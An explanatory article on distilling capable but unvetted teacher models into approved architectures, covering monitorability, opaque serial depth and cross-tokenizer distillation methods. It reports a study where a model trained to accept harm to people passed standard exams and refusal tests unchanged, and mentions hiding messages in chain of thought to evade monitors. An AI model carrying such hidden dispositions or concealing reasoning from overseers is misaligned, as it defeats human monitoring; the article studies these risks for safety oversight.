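# Distilling unvetted teacher models into approved student architectures

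## What does it mean for an unvetted model to teach an approved architecture?

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to save money, since a small student can learn much of what a large teacher does and costs far less to run. Distillation also transfers abilities between quite different kinds of network, which matters to anyone who hopes to make AI safer by limiting the designs that developers may deploy.

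Suppose a company owns a very capable model of unfamiliar design. Perhaps an earlier AI system designed it, and nobody fully understands how it processes information. The company's safety rules forbid deploying it because they allow only transformers, the design behind most current language models. So the company has the model answer 100,000 questions in mathematics, programming and law, and trains an ordinary transformer on the answers. The transformer improves at all three subjects, and the company deploys it. The company has followed its rules, since everything it deploys has an approved architecture, but the transformer learned everything in that last round of training from a model nobody had vetted.

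The case is invented, but the unfamiliar teacher may have a real counterpart. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. It is unclear how new the design is. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

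### Tokens, weights and architecture

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A tokenizer splits text into these tokens, and the set of tokens it can produce is the model's vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A simple normalisation turns the logits into probabilities. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this step thousands of times for a long answer.

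A model computes its logits through a long series of arithmetic operations. The architecture specifies those operations, their order, and where each result goes next. The weights are the numbers the model uses in those operations. There are often billions of them, and they usually start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher score. Later rounds of training, including distillation, adjust the same weights further. Two models with identical architectures can therefore have different weights and behave quite differently.

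A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. In each layer, an operation called attention draws on stored results for all the earlier tokens, weighting some heavily and others hardly at all. During a single pass, information can move up to higher layers or forward to later tokens, but never from a high layer back down to a low one. It can return to the lower layers only through the written token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide therefore has to be written out in working notes, which researchers call the chain of thought.

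A state-space model carries forward a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state, instead of a growing store of earlier results. At every token, part of the state's old content fades, something from the new token is added, and the output depends on what the state then holds. Most conversion studies use a state-space design called Mamba. The memory savings can be large. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, compared a transformer of one billion weights with a Mamba-based version of the same model. The transformer's store took up 128 mebibytes for a text of about 1,000 tokens and 2,048 mebibytes for one of about 16,000. The Mamba-based version needed 32 mebibytes at either length. However, its recall is weaker because a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text.

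### Capability and disposition

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and is measured by task accuracy. Disposition is what a model tends to choose when several actions are possible. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) separated capability from disposition by training two copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available transformer, on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending at a decision. One copy learned to continue with the choice that accepts harm to people, and the other with the choice that avoids it.

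The two copies then solved problems about equally well. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the harm-accepting copy scored 74.0% and the harm-avoiding copy 74.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, their scores were identical. Tang and Yen next gave both copies ManagerBench, a test in which the model acts as an agent with an operational goal and must either pursue the goal at a stated risk to someone's safety or accept a cost to avoid the risk. The harm-accepting copy avoided the harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3%. (The original model stood at 50.6%, so most of the gap comes from the copy that got worse.)

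Standard safety tests did not reveal this difference. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the copies complied 5.5% and 5.0% of the time. An overseer who relied on exams and refusal tests would have thought they were the same model. The harm-avoiding copy also grew more cautious where only property was at risk, so the training seems to have shifted the general balance between caution and getting the job done, as well as any specific regard for people.

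Both copies have exactly the same architecture, so an inspector who approves it for one has approved it for the other. The inspector therefore cannot vouch for a model's dispositions by approving its architecture. It is much less obvious what happens to a network's dispositions when a developer distils it into a different kind of network.

### Four things that may differ

"A different architecture" is often shorthand for several differences at once. Four of them matter:

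- **Form of computation.** The teacher may use attention while the student carries a fixed-size state, or the reverse.
- **Tokenizer.** If the two models split text differently, the teacher's probabilities refer to pieces that the student's vocabulary may not contain.
- **Starting weights.** The student may begin with weights copied from the teacher, with those of some other pretrained model, or with random numbers.
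- **Pretraining data.** What the student has already read affects what it takes from the teacher's text.

A student's form of computation, starting weights and tokenizer can each differ from the teacher's independently of the others. Moudgil and colleagues mainly changed the form of computation. They replaced the attention operation in each layer, initialized the other weights from the teacher, and kept its tokenizer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Bridge*, also distilled transformers into state-space models, but started every student from random weights. Tang and Yen distilled Qwen3-32B into Ministral-8B, among other models. Ministral-8B is also a transformer, but it comes from another company and has its own tokenizer, weights and pretraining.

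Suppose a laboratory distils a risk-tolerant transformer into a Mamba model that starts from random weights and has its own tokenizer, and finds no trace of the risk tolerance in the student. The architecture is only one possible explanation. The random start could explain the result on its own, because earlier work on hidden traits, as Tang and Yen summarise it, found reliable transfer largely where teacher and student shared a base model. The student may also have learned too little. When Moudgil and colleagues tried direct distillation into Mamba without their careful initialisation, the student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was above 100, against 13.86 for the teacher. The absence of a disposition in a model that predicts text this badly is weak evidence that the architecture blocked it. To credit the architecture, a study has to compare students that differ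 only in their form of computation.

### What an approval can certify

An architecture review is still useful, because some safety-relevant properties follow from the form of the computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines one such property, opaque serial depth, as the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. For an ordinary transformer, the count restarts at every written token. The Google DeepMind researchers calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. In a general recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token, the bound grows with the length of the text. A model with a persistent, unreadable memory has no bound. The researchers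 suggest that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures".

State-space models are probably a milder case than that advice suggests. Their recurrence is linear, so a computer can evaluate it in parallel, and the longest chain of sequential steps need not grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a version of the measure that an overseer can apply before training, using the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. From these, the overseer can establish how information flows, whether long reasoning has to pass through written text, and which inspection tools will work. In a transformer, for instance, researchers can look directly at which earlier tokens the attention operation weighted. Mamba has no such explicit record, and Wang and colleagues point out that reconstructing one becomes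 computationally impractical as texts grow longer.

The rest depends on the weights, including whether the written reasoning is legible and what the model tends to choose. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to ignore ordinary later training, including distillation, even when that training makes the chain of thought unreadable in practice. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) likewise treats opaque serial depth as a function of the architecture, while noting that a different training regime might still make a model's internal states much more opaque. Experiments support this distinction. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a written chain of thought, whereas reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase its control over what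 it writes there. The 100,000 answers in the opening case are model-generated data, which a review of the student's architecture would not cover.

Sheffield and colleagues note that a student with little opaque depth could inherit some dangers from a teacher with a lot of it, and they ask companies to disclose when they distil from such teachers. They worry about skills that the student could not have found by itself. The worst of these is steganography, which here means hiding messages inside an innocent-looking chain of thought. They report no experiment on this possibility.

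### The rule is hypothetical, and the evidence runs the other way

Published proposals on architecture are much weaker than an approved list. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several leading laboratories, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes a little further. It advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods give similar insight. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for externally verified reports on opaque depth, covering internal prototypes as well as released models, and for a public policy on designs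 that allow hidden reasoning. None of these proposals would require AI systems to use architectures that humans already know when designing their successors. No published work appears to advocate such a rule, so it is best treated as hypothetical.

A developer under such a rule might turn to distillation to reduce what IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up by staying with designs that people can monitor. If an unfamiliar architecture learns better, the developer could train a model with that architecture in the laboratory and then distil it into a transformer. Reducing the loss would make the rule easier to accept, provided the student does not acquire the teacher's dispositions along with its skills.

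Most published conversions use a transformer as the teacher and a state-space model as the student. Moudgil and colleagues explain that research on transformers is more mature and that many pretrained transformers are available, with the pretraining already paid for. State-space models are attractive because they can run faster. At a context of about 16,000 tokens, the model Moudgil and colleagues converted produced 8.5 times as many tokens per second as its teacher on the same hardware. Under the hypothetical rule, the approved student might well be the transformer instead, which is the kind of design the Frontier Model Forum prefers.

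Results from distilling transformers into state-space models may not hold in the reverse direction. A transformer student would not face the memory limit that hurts recall in a state-space student, but it might lack the hidden depth that its teacher relied on. Copying weights also requires the two networks to have matching parts. If an unfamiliar design has too few, the developer could train the student only on the teacher's text, or perhaps its probabilities. The conversion studies also set out to preserve performance. Moudgil and colleagues report perplexity and ten language benchmarks, none of which measures what the student would do when a goal conflicts with someone's safety.

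The student may learn the teacher's disposition along with its capability. The 100,000 answers contain worked solutions and nothing about risk to people, which gives some reason to expect that the student learns only the skill. But they also contain a very large number of small wording choices that another teacher would have made differently, and the student trains on all of them.

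## How does a student learn from a teacher built differently?

The company in the opening example trained its transformer on text the teacher had written. It could instead have trained the transformer to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, or let the transformer write its own answers and used the teacher to score them. Unlike copying weights, all three methods rely only on the models' outputs, so the models can have different architectures. The methods differ in how much access to the teacher the developer needs and how much the student can learn from each token.

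Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Any network flexible enough to compute roughly the same mapping can learn it from examples, even if its architecture is different. This is hard to see when knowledge is identified with a network's weights, as people tend to do. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, cite one project in which a non-recurrent network learned from a recurrent one, and another in which a convolutional network learned to mimic a recurrent one in speech recognition.

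### Training on the teacher's text

In sequence-level distillation, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict those answers one token at a time, just as in pretraining. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $q$ is the student's probability. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to every token in the teacher's answer. The formula doesn't use the teacher's architecture, weights or probabilities. The student splits the text with its own tokenizer, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

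Anyone who can query the teacher can therefore use this method. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers with access only to their public text, not their weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

Kim and Rush developed the method for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation of a sentence, but there are too many to list. Instead, they kept only the best translation of each sentence that a search through the teacher's likely outputs found. This was a crude approximation, because that translation held only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average in the English–German experiments.

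Without distillation, a student with 84 million weights scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it picked the most probable word at each step. Training on the teacher's translations raised the score to 18.9. Training it instead to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the original human translations gave only 15.4. Kim and Rush suggest that the student did better on the teacher's text because it had to learn only the region around the teacher's most probable translation, without using weights to model the rest.

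### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In logit distillation, the developer runs both models over the same text and trains the student to give every token in the vocabulary the probability that the teacher gives it:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_t \sum_k p(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log q(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The teacher's probability is $p$, and $k$ runs over the vocabulary. The developer needs the teacher's logits or probabilities, which many commercial services hide, and a way to match tokens if the vocabularies differ.

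A confident teacher may put nearly all its probability on one option, so the differences among the others barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the logits $z$ by a temperature $T$ before normalising them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and higher values spread them out. Both models use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. Raising the temperature also shrinks the corrections to the student by a factor of about $T^2$, so developers multiply this loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with ordinary training on correct answers, to keep the two in balance. A high temperature does not always help. Kim and Rush tried values between 1 and 2 for translation, and 1 worked best.

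Hinton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller student network made 146. The student made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, after the researchers adjusted a single number to correct its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

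### Scoring what the student writes

A student that trains on the teacher's text practises continuing the teacher's partial answers. In use, it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to situations it never saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training. The teacher then computes its own probability for each token in the student's answer. Training raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it for the others. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

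Two papers established the method for language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small transformers from the same family as their teacher. Averaged over three student sizes, it improved the students about twice as much as older methods did (2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 in translation and 1.9 in arithmetic). *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combined it with a different measure of the gap between teacher and student.

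The usual measure is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and Gu and colleagues reversed it:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it heavily penalises a student that gives little probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Logit distillation minimises forward KL, because its loss differs from forward KL only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it heavily penalises a student for producing outputs that the teacher almost never produces.

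Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two are equivalent only under conditions that rarely hold, such as a sufficiently capable student. A student with a different architecture may be unable to match its teacher, and the choice of measure then affects how it falls short. Under forward KL, the student spreads its probability over everything the teacher might write, and ends up giving some to text the teacher would not write. Reverse KL leads it to concentrate on the teacher's most common outputs and drop the rarer ones. Recent work on language models increasingly favours reverse KL, though Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task and that reverse KL gave less varied answers.

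On-policy distillation needs continuing access to the teacher's probabilities. It also needs a student that can already write passable answers, so it usually follows a round of training on text. It can go wrong in ways familiar from reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues found that their students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They suppressed this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling. They also adjusted the scores for length, because the unadjusted scores favoured short or empty answers.

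The method is now common. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers used it. They say the most common version uses little compute and has the teacher score only the tokens the student wrote. Each token's reward is $\log p - \log q$.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some point in an answer there are three possible next tokens, A, B and C, and the models give them these probabilities:

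| Token | Teacher | Student | Loss if the teacher wrote it | Reward if the student wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.69 |

Forward KL is $0.6\log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3\log(1) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.040 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Reverse KL is about 0.047 nats. It is larger here because the student's main error is choosing C too often, and reverse KL weights that error by the student's probability of 0.2 instead of the teacher's 0.1. The rewards in the last column, averaged over the student's own outputs, come to −0.047. This is the negative of reverse KL, so a student that maximises its average reward minimises reverse KL.

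With logit distillation at a temperature of 1, the slope of the loss for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.1 for A, 0 for B and +0.1 for C. Training moves against the slope, so it raises A's logit, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's, bringing the student closer to the teacher.

With text, the student sees only the token the teacher drew. If that is A, the slopes are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, so training lowers B even though the student's probability for B was already right. One time in ten the teacher draws C, and training then raises C when it should lower it. Averaged over many draws, the slopes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1 again, so the student learns the same thing from text as from logits, but with a lot of noise. A single draw carries at most about 1.3 bits of information on average, while the logits give the whole distribution at once.

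The student usually sees only one draw from each position, because the same preceding text almost never recurs in long answers. More draws would make the noise matter less, but the student has to generalise from similar positions elsewhere instead. If the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely answer, as Kim and Rush did, even the average over many examples differs from the teacher's probabilities. The student then learns to choose A nearly every time, although the teacher gave B a probability of 0.3.

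Text also leaves out anything the teacher computed without writing it down. This could matter a lot if the teacher relied on hidden depth that a transformer student lacks. *Stepwise-Querying* works around hidden reasoning by asking the teacher for a brief solution and then asking it to expand that solution. The expansions give the student more steps to learn from, but they may not be the steps the teacher originally used.

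### How well does capability cross?

DeepSeek's R1 model is probably the best-known case. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first used reinforcement learning to raise a precursor model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. It then built R1 with several further rounds of training, and trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. This was sequence-level distillation, which did not use R1's probabilities.

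The students outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relays DeepSeek's report that they also beat its attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning. So the small models learned something from the text that they had trouble discovering by themselves. When Niu and colleagues tested the Qwen student with seven billion weights, it scored 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, 87.4% on the MATH-500 competition problems and 46.9% on GPQA-Diamond. R1's far larger precursor had started from 15.6% on the same AIME.

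This is good evidence that text can transfer capability between model families, but weaker evidence that it can do so between architectures. R1 uses only a selected part of its weights for each token, while its students use all of theirs, but both R1 and its students are transformers that rely on attention.

Comparisons between the three methods are harder to interpret than they look. *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) replaced the vocabulary of Pythia, a small transformer, with that of its teacher, Qwen2-7B, so that the student could learn from the teacher's logits. The student with one billion weights averaged 49.9% on six tests of common sense and reading after training on the teacher's text, and 54.0% after logit distillation. Logit distillation scored an average of 4.4 points higher across both student sizes and both ways of prompting.

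However, the logit-trained student also trained on the datasets' correct answers, unlike the text-trained student. A student trained on those answers with no teacher scored 53.1%. A fairer estimate is therefore that the logits added 0.9 points for the logit-trained student, and between about half a point and two points for the other students tested. Training on the teacher's text gave a lower score than training on the correct answers alone, presumably because the teacher's answers were less reliable.

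Niu and colleagues more recently compared methods using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They first trained the student on 400,000 written solutions, which brought its average over six tests in mathematics, science and programming to 35.1%. Adding either of two methods that match the teacher's probabilities on fixed text raised the average to 35.7% or 35.9%, while adding on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised it to 40.7%.

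This comparison also has problems. A different model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions for the first stage, so the text and the scores came from different teachers. After that stage, the student scored only 1.5% on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the student was probably failing to give answers in the expected form. Without this test, the average gain from the on-policy stage is still 5.5 points.

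The on-policy stage was also efficient, raising the 2024 AIME score from 38.5% to 44.4% with 20,000 examples. Niu and colleagues estimate that further training on text would have needed about 482,000 more examples to reach the same score, and around 24 times as much computation. The exact ratio is uncertain because they extrapolated from two measurements. Even so, a developer with access to the teacher's probabilities has good reason to use them after an initial round of training on text.

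### Style without ability

Three years earlier, imitation had looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online and on other collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

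The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, one student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the student's content was wrong throughout. The raters often missed such errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by collecting more imitation data.

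"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" does report a case in which imitation worked, where the training data covered the task well. A student trained only on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia became much more accurate on that kind of question, coming close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

R1's students fit that exception. DeepSeek concentrated on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, gave the students full worked reasoning, and started from stronger base models. Training datasets have also grown. Niu and colleagues assume about 16,000 tokens per example when they estimate the computation required, so their 400,000 examples would total about 6.4 billion tokens. The largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used had 150 million.

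The later results therefore refute the pessimistic conclusion for reasoning tasks, at least when the developer has plenty of good data and a decent base model. They do not show that a student learns abilities its training data never exercises. It is also unclear how much the reasoning, the amount of data and the better base models each contributed to the improvement, because all three changed together.

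The 2023 result casts doubt on the hope that distillation will transfer only capability. In that experiment, the student easily picked up the teacher's style but not its ability, which shows that students do not always learn ability first. The result does not show that dispositions transfer as easily as style, because style is much shallower than a disposition such as willingness to accept risk to people.

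### Selecting answers by correctness

Developers usually train on only part of what the teacher writes. Where a question has a known answer, they can sample several solutions, check the final answer of each and discard the wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes a typical case. The researchers had a teacher attempt each of 1,373 problems, sampling as many as 64 solutions per round for the problems it kept getting wrong. They kept one randomly chosen correct solution for each problem and dropped the problems that had none, which left 1,363 examples.

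Keeping only the teacher's solutions that reach the right answer removes a lot of bad training data, but it doesn't check the method. Suppose 30% of a teacher's solutions take a shortcut that a careful engineer would refuse. If the shortcut gives the right answer as often as the careful method, 30% of the selected solutions will contain it. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the careful method only 60%, the shortcut's share of the student's training data rises to 39%.

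Something similar happened when DeepSeek trained R1's precursor, rewarding only correct answers in a required format. The model became very good at mathematics, but it also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, because nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Language mixing is easy to notice, and DeepSeek could measure it by counting words, but an unusual tolerance of risk might not appear in a mathematics solution at all.

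Tang and Yen's two copies of Qwen3-32B, one harm-accepting and one harm-avoiding, got almost the same exam scores, so a correctness filter would have kept about as many answers from each. The filter also couldn't have checked answers to questions about how much risk to accept, because those questions have no answer key.

It can be hard to tell which model's habits passed through the filter. The teacher that produced the 1,363 examples was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. An overseer vetting the source of the examples would have to examine both models.

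## How can a student match a teacher that splits text into different tokens?

Logit distillation and on-policy distillation both require matching the teacher's tokens with the student's. An unfamiliar teacher may well split text differently from the approved student, because models from different companies usually have different tokenizers. Training the student on the teacher's text avoids this problem but loses the teacher's probabilities.

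Researchers have proposed many ways to compare the teacher's and student's probabilities despite their different tokens. Most use only the two tokenizers and the models' outputs. The methods differ mainly in how much of the teacher's distribution they preserve.

### One word, two splits

Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, use the word "Hundreds" as an example. The student has a single token for it, while the teacher writes "Hund" and then "reds". If a text begins "Hundreds of people", the two models read it like this:

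| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Hundreds | of | people | |
| Teacher | Hund | reds | of | people |

At position 2, the student predicts what comes after "Hundreds", while the teacher predicts what comes after "Hund". A student that copied the teacher would learn to write "reds" after "Hundreds". The teacher's predictions would be wrong for the student at every later position too, because the teacher stays one token behind.

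At position 1, both models predict the start of the text, so comparing their predictions makes sense. But the student's vocabulary has a token for "Hundreds" and the teacher's doesn't. The teacher's probability for "Hund" also covers any other word it would begin with those letters.

Misaligned positions are the easier problem. A program runs both tokenizers on the same text and records the character at which each token ends. Wherever a student token and a teacher token end at the same character, the program ends a chunk. "Hundreds" then becomes one chunk containing one student token and two teacher tokens, and the words after it line up again. Most recent methods start this way.

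Most chunks contain one student token and one teacher token. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) counted chunks for two small students, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. These one-to-one chunks made up 98.2% of the total for Llama-3.2-1B and 90.6% for Gemma3-1B, although only 36% of Gemma's vocabulary had an exact counterpart in Qwen's. Presumably, common words are single tokens in both vocabularies and most of the mismatched entries are rare.

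But the exceptions can matter a lot. Llama has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, while Qwen splits numbers into single digits. In a mathematics text, this mismatch affects nearly every number above 9.

### Matching by rank, spelling or context

Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, avoided the vocabulary problem by ignoring which token each probability belongs to. Their method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences:

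$$L_{\text{ULD}} = \sum_i \left| p_{(i)} - q_{(i)} \right|$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the teacher's $i$-th largest probability and $q_{(i)}$ the student's. If one vocabulary is smaller, zeros fill the gap.

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge is", and the models give these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| open | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| closed | 0.1 | 0.6 |

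The two models' predictions differ widely, with a forward KL divergence of about 0.57 nats. But both sorted lists are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, so the ULD loss is zero and the student learns nothing from it. ULD preserves the sizes of the teacher's probabilities but discards which tokens they belong to.

Developers normally add the ordinary loss on the text itself, which makes this less of a problem. If the text continues "The bridge is safe", that loss raises the student's probability for "safe". But the student still doesn't learn that the teacher gave "open" a higher probability than "closed". The original version of ULD also didn't correct for misaligned positions. According to Yang and colleagues, it compared the first position with the first, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter sequence ended.

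MultiLevelOT extends ULD's approach. Both methods use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least change. MultiLevelOT applies it to whole sequences as well as single tokens, and measures the change in several ways. It therefore uses more of the surrounding text, but still builds on ranked probabilities.

Another approach pairs tokens by spelling. FuseLLM aligns the two token sequences by minimum edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. A related rule, MinED, pairs each student token with the teacher token closest in spelling. This matches most words to themselves, but tokens with similar spellings can have different meanings. If the teacher's vocabulary had no token for "legal", the nearest one might be "regal", and the student would learn the wrong word's probability.

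Contextual Dynamic Mapping (CDM) tries to avoid such mistakes by using the models' predictions at each point in the text to decide which tokens correspond. But CDM is slower than ordinary distillation with a shared tokenizer. On the same hardware, Sreenivas and colleagues measured 5.25 seconds per training step for CDM and 0.59 seconds for ordinary distillation.

Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation (DSKD) compares the models' internal states, the numbers each network computes before it produces logits. It trains extra components to translate one model's states into the other's space, and uses attention across the two models to align their token sequences. The method can use information that never reaches the teacher's output. But a poor translation makes the comparison unreliable, and the developer needs access to the teacher's internal states. If the teacher has an unfamiliar design, the developer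 may not know which states to use.

### Scoring the whole chunk

Once the text is in chunks, both models can compute the probability of the characters in a chunk. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) introduces a method based on this, Approximate Likelihood Matching (ALM). ALM multiplies each model's token probabilities within the chunk and trains the student to match the teacher's result.

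Suppose the teacher splits "Hundreds" into "Hund" and "reds", and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. This time the student splits the word differently, into "Hundred" and "s", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. No token matches, but the products are comparable:

$$P_{\text{teacher}} = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40 \qquad P_{\text{student}} = 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

ALM treats the chunk as having two outcomes, in which the model either writes these characters in these tokens or does something else. The teacher's probabilities for the two outcomes are 0.40 and 0.60, and the student's are 0.28 and 0.72. The KL divergence between them is

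$$0.40 \log\frac{0.40}{0.28} + 0.60 \log\frac{0.60}{0.72} \approx 0.033 \text{ nats}$$

Training reduces this by making the student more likely to write "Hundreds". (ALM can also use other measures of the gap.)

So ALM keeps the chunk's actual text and the teacher's overall probability for it, but discards how the teacher divided the remaining 0.60 among other continuations. The loss for this chunk would be the same whether the teacher had put all of the 0.60 on "Thousands" or on "Nobody".

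### Going down to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values, and every tokenizer's output can be converted to bytes. A developer can therefore compare the teacher's and student's predictions for the next byte. The teacher's probability that the next byte is "H" is the sum of its probabilities for all the tokens that begin with "H".

Byte-Level Distillation converts the teacher's probabilities into probabilities over bytes and gives the student a temporary output layer that also predicts bytes. Both models then predict the same 256 outcomes, so the method can handle vocabularies with little in common. The developer removes the temporary layer after training, so the deployed student keeps its approved form. However, the method requires changes to the student during training and several predictions for each word.

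*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) takes a more exact approach for tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding, which makes longer tokens by repeatedly merging pairs of shorter ones. Its algorithms calculate the probability a model would give to a text split by another model's tokenizer. If the other tokenizer's vocabulary is a subset of the model's own, the result is exact and takes a fixed number of model runs per token. For arbitrary vocabularies, the exact method can be slow, so the paper adds a faster approximation.

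### Projecting one vocabulary onto another

Many vocabularies overlap heavily, and a method called GOLD takes advantage of this. It uses KL divergence to directly compare tokens that have the same spelling in both vocabularies, and ULD's cruder sorting for the rest.

Sreenivas and colleagues found a serious flaw in GOLD. The loss on the shared tokens falls when the student gives them more probability, which must come from the unshared tokens. With a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, the unshared tokens include numbers such as "201". Training therefore lowers the probability of these numbers even when the teacher would have written them. The sorting step doesn't help, since it may pair "201" with an unrelated symbol of the same rank.

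X-Token uses a table of weights to translate the student's probabilities into the teacher's vocabulary. A token with the same spelling in both vocabularies gets a weight of 1. Otherwise, X-Token splits the student's token with the teacher's tokenizer and gives each piece a tenth of the weight of the one before. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits "201" into "2", "0" and "1", which get weights of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the student gives "201" a probability of 0.5, X-Token adds about 0.45 to the student's total for "2", then compares that total with the teacher's probability for "2".

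This fixes the flaw, because the student no longer loses probability for starting a number when the teacher would too. But it discards most of the detail within the number. The tokens "201" and "250" both count mainly as "2", so the student has to learn the difference largely from the text.

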